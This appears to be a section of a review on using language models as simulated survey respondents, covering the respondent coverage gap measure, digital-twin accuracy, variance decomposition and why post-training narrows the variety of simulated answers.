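Averages, spreads and correlations between pairs of questions don't show whether a simulated population contains the same kinds of people as the real one. Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions, and half the public answers yes to all of them while the other half answers no to all of them. A simulation that draws each answer independently can match the real 50% yes rate on every question. But nearly all its respondents will say yes to between 35 and 65 questions, and none will resemble a real person.

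Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure that detects this, the respondent coverage gap (RCG). It treats each answer profile as a point. The distance between two points is the average difference between two respondents' answers across the questions. For each real person, the method finds the distance to the nearest simulated respondent, and then takes the 95th percentile of these distances, so the result reflects the people the simulation covers worst but ignores extreme outliers. It then divides by the same percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person:

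RCG = d₉₅(human → simulated) / d₉₅(human → human).

A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as another human sample would. At 1.25, the poorly covered people are 25% farther from their nearest simulated counterpart than such people normally are from the nearest other person.

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They formed groups, such as women in their thirties, whose members shared up to eight attributes, and compared 100 people from each group with 100 simulated respondents given the same description. Each prompt included up to three of the respondent's earlier answers so the model could stay consistent.

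They also tested three statistical methods that use no language model. Independent sampling draws each answer from the human frequencies for that question and ignores connections between questions. A Gaussian copula draws one random number per question from correlated normal distributions and converts each number into an answer according to the human frequencies. It reproduces those frequencies and, approximately, how strongly each pair of questions is related. A latent class model divides people into two types and draws answers independently within each type, so it captures only the connections that come from differences between the types.

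| | RCG, values survey | After calibration | RCG, election survey | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | – | 1.000 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | – | 1.143 | – |
| Independent sampling | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
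| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |

All six models covered the public worse than independent sampling did, but they failed in different ways. The difference appears when distance is measured in reverse, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person. On the values survey, Llama 3.3 70B had a reverse ratio of 0.72, so its respondents clustered around common profiles and left the rest of the public uncovered. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b had reverse ratios of 1.14 to 1.21, which means some of their respondents combined answers in ways that were unusual among real people.

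These are mostly small models, but stronger ones did only slightly better. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched or slightly beat independent sampling. Giving the models all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, also improved coverage, but no model or setting matched the copula.

Larger simulated samples also help, because more points leave smaller gaps. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, the RCG on the values survey fell to between 1.09 and 1.13 for the three models tested at that size, and to 1.003 for independent sampling. Kumagae and Kaneko estimate very roughly that these models would need 500,000 to 700,000 simulated respondents per group to reach an RCG of 1.

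### Why correcting each question isn't enough

The calibrated figures in the table come from adjusting the simulated answers to match the human frequencies on every question. For a question with ordered answers, the method ranks the simulated respondents by their answers and stretches those answers to fit the human distribution. This restores missing extremes. It also brought all six models below independent sampling, presumably because their answers contain some real connections between questions.

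But calibration corrects one question at a time, so it mostly preserves how respondents rank on each. Suppose a model gives the same respondents the highest answers on both taxes and immigration, although people's views on the two are only weakly related. After calibration, those respondents will still rank highest on both. And if a model has given everyone the same answer to a question, its output doesn't indicate who should hold the minority view. The calibrated models therefore still had higher RCGs than the copula.

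The 37-model audit found a similar gap with a different method. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a simple classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones by their answers. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across the models, the median score was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97. The classifier could not tell respondents generated by a copula from real ones.

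### Could the settings explain the lack of variety?

A study that runs each persona once at a temperature of zero records only the model's most likely answer for that persona. Suppose every persona has a 60% chance of saying yes. At a temperature of zero, they all say yes and the variance is zero, although the model's probabilities imply a variance of 0.24. Such a study can't measure variation within a persona, and its results don't prove that the model predicts everyone will agree.

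The same setting can also exaggerate differences between personas. If half of them have a 51% chance of saying yes and the other half 49%, at a temperature of zero everyone in the first half says yes and everyone in the second half says no. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the European Social Survey experiment may be exaggerated in this way, because it ran at a temperature of zero.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from runs at temperatures above zero. The Singapore and Korean studies used a temperature of 1, and the audits of Lithuanian employees used 0.7 or the provider's default. Kumagae and Kaneko used default settings and then tried temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, which changed each model's RCG by at most 0.033. A single run at a temperature above zero captures the total spread, but it can't show how much of it lies within personas.

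The Lithuanian team sent 30 of the profiles to each of 31 models, 20 times per profile. The follow-up audit found that the median model's repeated answers to the same profile varied about as much as a choice between 1.4 equally likely options, compared with 3.9 for the answers of different employees. The profiles barely predicted how an employee would answer, so people with the same profile should differ almost as much as employees in general.

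The same audit tested 14 "decision models", a type of language model released in late 2026 that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of text. Recording only the most likely answer discards the variance within personas, which made up between 70% and 98% of the variance these probabilities implied. Drawing answers at random from the probabilities brought every model's item distributions closer to the human ones. But it made the pattern of correlations between items less human-like for all 14 models, because the draws for different items were independent. A study at a temperature of zero may therefore understate the spread of answers to single questions, but adding randomness does not fix unrealistic combinations of answers.

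### Is it fair to compare models with statistical methods?

The three statistical methods in the coverage study have an advantage over a language model because they start from human answers to the survey's own questions. They were even fitted to data from the people whose answers they then had to match. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore treat them as reference points, not competitors. A researcher with no human data couldn't use any of them. The comparison with another human sample doesn't have this problem and is enough to show that all six models left people uncovered.

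Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made the test fairer by fitting a copula only to data from the 163 employees whose profiles the models didn't receive. They combined five comparisons with the human data, including item distributions and correlations, into a single score from 0 to 1. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.814 in the first audit, nearly the same as this copula's 0.824. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.886.

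The copula still had some advantage because its 163 employees were also part of the group that defined the human result, so in the follow-up Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored everything against the other 100 employees alone. The copula's average fell to 0.75, a second sample of 100 real people averaged 0.79, and the best model reached 0.84. Two of the five parts of the score differ a great deal even between real samples of this size, so the model's higher average doesn't show that it resembled the employees more closely than real people did. On item distributions, which are more stable, the second human sample scored 0.99 and no model exceeded 0.90.

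The two audits share authors and the same 263 employees, so they are not independent confirmations. But the Singapore and Korean studies also found too little spread, using different questions in different countries.

### Where the spread does match

Simulated answers come closest to human variety on some well-known controversies and on differences between social groups. In Singapore, simulated answers about homosexuality had 70% of the human standard deviation, the highest share for any item. Lam, Voo and Ma suggest that GPT-5.4 identified this as the one moral issue that currently divides the country. In the European Social Survey experiment, simulated answers about children's obedience varied more than people's.

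In the 37-model audit, the models' answers varied too little overall, but switching a persona between manager and non-manager moved them by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees.

How closely simulated spread matches human spread can also depend on the measure. In the Korean study, the middle half of simulated mobile-skills scores covered a range 97% as wide as the middle half of human scores, but the standard deviation was only 73% of the human one because the extremes were missing. In the follow-up audit, GPT-5.4-mini's answers had an average correlation between items of 0.23, almost the same as the human figure of 0.22, but only 28% of the human standard deviation.

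## Can a simulated respondent match a particular person?

A persona prompt with a few dozen facts describes a type of person, and people of that type still disagree with one another. One remedy is to give the model much more information about one person, such as a long interview or hundreds of earlier answers. Companies sell simulated respondents of this kind as "digital twins". To test one, researchers ask the real person and the simulated one the same new questions and compare their answers.

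### Two hours of interview

The best-known positive result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). (A different team found the "correct answer" effect in GPT-3.5.) An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The team gave a model each participant's interview transcript and had it answer as that person.

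In the original version, which used GPT-4o, the simulated respondents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports a figure of about 70% for simulations based on demographic facts alone. Both figures are relative to the participants' own consistency, so 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the answers matched.

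The team revised the paper in late 2026 and reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how many simulated answers to 150 survey questions matched the participants' answers. The last column gives each figure divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Prediction based on | Matching answers | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
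| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the relative scale without using any information about individuals. Giving the model a person's demographic facts barely improves on that score. Giving it the person's interview closes half the gap between that score and the person's own consistency, and giving it both the interview and survey answers closes two-thirds.

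The richer descriptions also made the simulated respondents less like the model's default. For 200 of the participants, Park and colleagues ran a prompt with no personal information. Simulated respondents built from demographic facts agreed with this generic respondent on 75% of answers and with the real person on 61%. Those built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic respondent on 64% and with the real person on 73%. Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after collecting the data.

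### A weaker result with new questions

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset by Toubia and colleagues (2025), contains 2,058 US adults' answers to more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Simulated respondents built from these records predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the participants' own retest accuracy. This looks similar to the interview result.

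Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same participants to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 answered for each of 1,784 participants, with that participant's earlier answers in the prompt.

To score accuracy, the team divided the average distance between the simulated and human answers by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between simulated and human answers across participants.

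| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Even without personal information, the correlation isn't zero, because some participants saw different versions of the same question. A correlation of 0.197 means the simulated answers account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² = 0.039). Lowering the temperature to zero raised the correlation to 0.232, the best result of any setting. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released after GPT-4.1, did no better.

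### How both results can be true

An accuracy score measures how close simulated answers are to people's real ones, whereas a correlation across people measures how well the simulation puts those people in order. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who answer 2 and 4 on a 7-point scale. The average error is one point whether the simulation gives them both a 3 or gives them 3 and 5, but only the second pair of answers ranks them correctly. Similarly, on a question about feeling a lack of control, adding the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

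The result also depends on whether the correlation is calculated across people or across questions. In the original interview study, the team correlated each participant's answers with the simulated answers across questions. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others, so a model that predicts the usual answers will score well for every participant without telling any of them apart. In the revised study, the interview-based respondents' personality scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.83 across the five traits within each person, but at 0.56 across people within each trait.

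The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the difference, because 0.56 is still far above 0.197. On survey items with ordered answers, the revised study found a correlation across people of 0.57 for simulations based on interviews and 0.64 for those based on interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. These are polychoric correlations, which estimate how strongly the opinions behind the answer categories are related. They usually come out higher than ordinary correlations, but the gap between these results and the megastudy's is too large for the formula alone to explain.

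A more likely reason is that the questions closely resembled what the model had been told. The interviews and the General Social Survey both covered family, work and politics. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The interviews helped much less in the economic games, which measured behaviour with money at stake. Within each game, the average correlation between simulated and real choices was 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own choices two weeks apart. On these tasks, one of the strongest models of 2026 did no better than GPT-4.1 did in the megastudy.

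### Subtracting the item's average

Ahn and colleagues worked out how much of a person's answer a simulation could capture in principle, and how much it actually captures. The example below goes through the three steps of their method for an invented respondent, Ana, who answers each of two items twice on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Tax, first time | Tax, second time | Immigration, first time | Immigration, second time |
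|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's answer | 80 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Average of all people | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Ana's deviation | +30 | +20 | 0 | +10 |
| Person signal | +15 | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Person-by-item signal | +10 | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Noise | +5 | −5 | −5 | +5 |

The first step subtracts the item's average from each answer, which leaves Ana's deviations. The second separates the part of each deviation that she repeats, the stable signal, from the part that changes, the noise. The third splits the stable signal into her person signal, which is her average deviation of +15, and the person-by-item signal, which is the remainder for each item. In the table, the last three rows add up to the deviation. With real data, two answers are too few to estimate these values reliably for one person, so the team used generalizability theory to estimate the variance of each part across all participants.

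The first step alone changes how the simulations look. With z for a human answer, ẑ for the simulated one and z̄ for the human average on the item, the team calculated

R² = Corr²(z − z̄, ẑ − z̄)

over all combinations of person and item. A model that gives everyone the human average scores nothing on this measure, however accurate it is. The team also scored the item's average as a prediction in its own right, always calculating it from other participants' answers.

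| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, item's average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

SocSci210 is a collection of 210 social science experiments, and these figures come from the 40 that the model had not seen in training. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate than simulating individuals in all three datasets and in the re-scored GPT-3 predictions from the 2016 election survey. The Twin-2K-500 result looked good at first because the simulated respondents reached 89% of retest accuracy, but predicting each item's average reached 93%.

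The R² of 4.44% is small, but higher than chance would produce. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the simulated answers to other participants within each megastudy experiment 10,000 times, and R² never rose above 0.036%. The model therefore extracts some information about the particular person from the prompt.

### Signal and noise

A low R² would not count against the simulation if people's deviations were mostly unpredictable noise. Twin-2K-500 can show whether they were, because its participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The analysis covered 49 items and 2,057 people.

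| Part of the deviations | Share of variance | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

"Recovered" means the share of that signal a straight-line prediction from the simulated or earlier answers could explain. The measure is lenient because it doesn't penalise answers for being too high or too bunched together.

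The two signals together make up 61.2% of the variance, the most any predictor could explain. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3%, or about 9% of that maximum. Most of the variance the model missed was therefore a lasting feature of the person.

Even a person's own earlier answers recover only 58% of the person-by-item signal, because those answers also contain noise. If an answer consists of a signal with variance 54.8 and noise with variance 37.5 (after removing shifts in the person's overall level), the signal's share of the variance is 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5) = 59%, close to the measured figure. Researchers rarely have such answers, since they use simulations to ask new questions.

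### What richer descriptions and training add

In the megastudy, GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero had an R² of 0.10% when the prompt contained nothing about the person, 2.19% with 14 demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. Most of the gain in person-by-item signal came from the demographic facts, which raised recovery from 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points of the variance. Adding the hundreds of further answers raised it to 4.3.

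Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for data with many predictors, to the same records. It achieved an R² of 9.0% in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the item it was predicting, but the result still shows that the records hold usable information that the language models failed to use.

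Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 (training it further) on human answers made its megastudy answers much more varied, raising the typical standard deviation from 63% to 93% of the human one. Surprisingly, its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points, so the spread of answers alone would have been a misleading measure of the training's success. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced recovery of this signal from 5.7 to 0.5 percentage points.

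Training can help when it covers the questions the model will be asked. In the interview study, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the target questions, and the share of matching answers rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. With only demographic facts in the prompt, the same training reached 62.2%. Such gains can transfer poorly to new studies. In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model had an R² of 7.6% on the studies it had trained on but 0.7% on new ones, where an untuned GPT-4o-mini reached 1.8%.

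### Why the right spread can belong to the wrong people

A little algebra shows why spread and individual accuracy can pull in opposite directions. Let r be the correlation between simulated and human deviations on an item, and k the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one. If the simulation gets the item's average right, its mean squared error, in units of human variance, is

1 + k² − 2kr.

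The table applies this to a correlation of 0.2, about the megastudy's average.

| Spread of simulated answers (k) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.63 | 1.14 |
| 0.93 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.60 |

The error is smallest when k, the ratio of the simulated spread to the human spread, equals the correlation r. Simulated answers predict a person's answer better than the item's average does only if k is less than 2r, which here means a spread below 40% of the human one. The megastudy's spread of 63% was already too wide for such a weak correlation, and widening it to 93% would increase the error even if the correlation stayed the same.

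A researcher who wants the best guess about each person should therefore accept simulated answers that vary less than people's real answers do. For a realistic sample, the researcher needs the full spread, but unless the correlation between simulated and real answers is close to 1, much of that spread will be unrelated to the particular people in the sample. The two aims conflict less as the correlation rises. In the interview study, the answers of simulated respondents given both interviews and survey answers had 87% of the human spread on ordered survey items, about the same as those of a conventional statistical model trained to predict the survey answers (85%).

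### Missing information or a missed opportunity?

Recovery averaged a tenth, but it was much higher on policy questions. On the ten of the 49 Twin-2K-500 items that asked whether participants supported a policy, GPT-4.1-mini recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4% of the variance in deviations, roughly a quarter of the stable signal in people's answers (55.7% of the variance). On 29 items outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4%, although the stable signal was nearly as large (49.7%).

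The records include party and political ideology, which bear directly on support for policies, so the information may have been more relevant. The model may also be better at using political clues than other clues. Ahn and colleagues say their data can't separate these explanations. The ridge regression suggests that both play a part, because it found information the model had missed but still left about three-quarters of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500 unexplained. Politics isn't always easy to simulate, however. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations than average for political outcomes in the megastudy.

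*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the interview study, also found that relevant answers helped. It simulated older Europeans' attitudes to retirement and money, using either seven demographic facts or about 175 survey answers per person. The longer descriptions brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one. With demographic facts alone, the simulated respondents gave too few wrong answers and too few "don't know" responses to questions about finance. The longer descriptions reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

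The estimate of a tenth has other limits. Ahn and colleagues analysed only items with ordered, bounded scales, which excluded 77 of the 126 items in Twin-2K-500. Their estimate that the model recovered 9% of the person-by-item signal in the megastudy uses the noise level from Twin-2K-500, because the megastudy asked each question only once. If only 40% of the variance in the megastudy were stable, instead of the assumed 61%, the figure would be about 16%. The newest model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, is from 2025, and nobody has yet applied the full three-step analysis to a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5.

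### Predicting one questionnaire from another

In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) ran a narrower experiment that controlled exactly what information the model received about a person. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. For each student, they put the answers to one questionnaire in the prompt and had the model fill in the other six, repeating this with each questionnaire in the prompt. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, open-weight models from 2024 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

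The larger models reproduced the pattern of relationships between traits fairly well, but exaggerated their strength. The slope of a line relating the model's correlations to the human ones was 0.52 for the smallest Qwen assistant model and 1.53 for the largest. At a slope of 1.5, when the human correlation is higher by 0.2, the model's is higher by 0.3 on average.

Noise in the human answers could produce some of this exaggeration, because noise weakens the correlations between those answers. In a similar experiment that started from personality answers, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that correcting for noise brought the slope close to 1. Hsu and colleagues still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

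We would expect exaggerated relationships if a model infers everything from the one questionnaire it has. Suppose that life satisfaction and loneliness correlate at −0.5 among students, and that a model converts each satisfaction score directly into a loneliness score. Its loneliness scores will correlate at −1 with satisfaction, but only at 0.5 with the students' real loneliness. This is the same over-determination described earlier, except that the model is working from a questionnaire instead of a list of facts.

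Hsu and colleagues also tested whether the models' internal activity contained information missing from their answers. They trained a regression to predict students' scores from a model's internal activity just before it answered. In Llama 3 8B, 78 of 96 predictions were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.29. Across nine models, the slopes calculated from internal activity ranged from 1.38 to 1.77. Even the smallest models had slopes above 1.4, although their answers showed weak relationships between traits. This could mean that small models contain information about a person that doesn't affect their answers. But the regression was trained on human answers, which the models were not given, and a test on artificial data showed that the method itself inflates the slopes.

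## Why do simulated respondents resemble one another, and what restores variety?

Simulated respondents often give answers that vary too little. Wu, Peng and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025 in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2026). Nine of the studies checked the variance of the answers, and seven found it lower than in people. Researchers blame a lack of information about each person, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, or the model's reliance on stereotypes, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

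### Guessing from too little information

The best guesses about individuals vary less than people's real answers do, so a narrow spread in simulated answers could be a feature of prediction in general rather than of language models in particular.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this with a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open-weight models each participant's demographics and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict that person's answers to 14 others. They compared the models with two conventional statistical methods, which learned from about 960 other participants' answers to the same 14 questions.

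| | Exact matches | Standard deviation (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 46.6% | 0 |
| Logistic regression, demographic facts only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest, all the information | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate but produced less spread than two of the language models. Ku and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes partly from the task itself. But their prompts included how the whole population had answered each question. Most silicon samples don't include this information, and it may have widened the spread.

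The comparison is also limited in principle, because the random forest gave its single best guess for each person. Best guesses should have a narrow spread, but random draws from a model's answer probabilities shouldn't.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, and Wu and colleagues both trace the narrowing to the objective on which language models train, which they think favours typical answers. The mathematics doesn't support this. The standard objective, cross-entropy, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If 60% of people who fit a description say yes, and the model gives yes a probability of q, the average penalty is

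−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

This reaches its minimum of 0.67 at q = 0.6 and rises to 0.98 at q = 0.9. The objective therefore rewards a model for reproducing disagreement. Limited information can explain why answers vary little when the temperature is zero or the model treats the task as making a best guess, but it doesn't explain why random draws would vary little.

### What post-training removes

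If the basic training objective caused the narrowing, base models would show it too. Ziaei measured the spread of answers at successive stages of one model's training, from the base Llama 3.1 70B to the assistant Tulu 3. The test used 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from 12 countries, with a persona of about 60 words for each participant and a temperature of zero.

| Stage of training | Exact matches | Standard deviation, five Western countries (people = 1) | Standard deviation, seven other countries (people = 1) |
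|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example replies | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on which replies people prefer | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Nearly all the loss of variety happened at the first stage, when the model learned to follow instructions, and accuracy barely improved. The base model's answers varied too much, and its average error was the largest of the four. It also needed a differently formatted prompt, which could account for some of the change.

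In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. In one task, the models replied in free text as individual participants, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer categories. In the other task, the tested models stated what percentage of a group would choose each answer. The table shows the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution, so lower is better. Giving each answer an equal share scores 0.582.

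| | As individuals, base | As individuals, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Two of the three post-trained models did worse than a baseline of equal shares for every answer when they answered as individuals, even at a temperature of 1.5. The same two models were the best at stating the percentages. Post-training had not erased their information about how people disagree, but their answers didn't reflect it when they played one person at a time.

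The effect extends beyond surveys. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured the probability that models gave each response. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but they have grown. For the Qwen family's instruction-tuned models, the gap was 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

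Binz and colleagues found that a model's most likely answer matches people's responses less often after post-training. Post-training therefore can't only be making the model more certain of the answers it already favoured, because that would leave its most likely answer unchanged. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays its usual assistant character, who in turn plays the survey participant, and that this makes its answers less varied. Nobody has yet tested this against simpler explanations.

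A narrower possible cause is safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and may make them cautious about controversial opinions. Ku and colleagues tested versions of their three models with this training largely removed by deleting the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusal.

| | Exact matches, original | Exact matches, refusal removed | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, refusal removed |
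|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.3% | 45.2% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 45.4% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Deleting the refusal direction made two of the three models less varied and none more accurate, so refusal is unlikely to be a general cause of the narrowing. This is consistent with the comparisons with base models, because the deletion leaves the other effects of post-training in place.

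### One stereotype per group

A model that relies on stereotypes should exaggerate the differences between groups and understate those within them. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the differences between the answers of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. These differences were about 70% as large in base models as among humans, and about twice as large in post-trained models as among humans. The post-trained result fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that personas influenced simulated answers too strongly.

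*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that simulated respondents resemble one another because post-training rewards replies that users like. A model may therefore treat a mention of someone's background as a clue to what the user wants, and answer with the most common view in that group.

Stereotypes don't explain every case, though. One of Ziaei's questions is whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. A version of Tulu 3 further trained on survey answers chose 1, the socially acceptable answer, for all 1,544 participants. The participants' own answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. A model that relied on national stereotypes would have given different answers for different countries.

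### Life stories written by base models

A short persona prompt gives every 40-year-old teacher the same description. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, replaces it with a life story that a base model writes in response to an open question such as "Tell me about yourself". Two respondents of the same age and occupation then have different pasts, which can produce lasting differences between them that demographic prompts leave out.

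The stories are fictional, so Kang has to match their narrators to a real population. Each narrator answers survey questions, which give a probability for each demographic trait. A narrator's match with a real participant is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the participant's traits. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.9, in her forties with probability 0.5 and a university graduate with probability 0.8, her match with a participant who has all three traits is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. An algorithm then either pairs participants with narrators one to one to maximize the total match, or gives each participant the best-matching narrator.

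Base models prompted with these stories came closer to the distributions of human opinion in Pew surveys than earlier persona methods did, including for under-represented groups. Their answers were also more internally consistent, but this is an improvement only up to the human level, and many simulated respondents are already more consistent than people. In later experiments, a base model wrote longer stories in the form of interviews, and a post-trained model rejected incoherent ones. The resulting respondents reproduced US partisans' tendency to exaggerate what the other side thinks of them.

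Life stories therefore improve the spread and shape of the distribution, which is the second level of success. They can't be expected to reach the third level, matching particular people, because a participant shares only demographic traits with the narrator.

### Asking for the distribution

Instead of simulating individuals, researchers can also ask the model what share of a population would give each answer. In an air travel example from *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B named only two destinations across 300 separate choices, but 35 when asked once for the whole distribution. That example measures only variety. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested accuracy by comparing both methods with human data on nine tasks, and most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they stated the distribution. Doudkin's simulated panels, described earlier,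 likewise had about twice the error of directly stated percentages.

A researcher who needs individual answers can draw them at random from the stated distribution. Ziaei did this with GPT-4o on the question about domestic violence, where its answers had not varied at all. This restored the spread, but exact matches fell by 12 percentage points. Some loss was to be expected, because extra spread makes individual predictions worse unless the varied answers are matched to the right people.

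Having a model state the distribution of answers to a question can improve the average and the spread for that question, but it doesn't produce individual respondents. Answers drawn separately from the distributions for taxes and immigration are unrelated, just as they are with random seeds. Asking for the joint distribution of all the answers isn't practical, because 20 questions with five options each have about 95 trillion possible combinations.

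### Training on distributions

Fine-tuning can directly teach a model how a group's answers are distributed. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one group answered one question, and trained models to predict each group's distribution of answers. This reduced the gap between predicted and human distributions by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups not in the training data.

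Training on individuals' answers can also make simulated respondents more alike. Ziaei trained the preference-tuned version of Tulu 3 on pairs of right and wrong answers for particular participants. Exact matches rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation fell from 0.64 to 0.50 times the human one, and to 0.11 in Nigeria. By Ziaei's estimate, a best guess based on the persona alone would have kept about 0.31 on average, so for Nigeria the model lost even differences that the personas could have supported. By contrast, in an earlier case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on human answers widened its spread but made it worse at capturing individuals.

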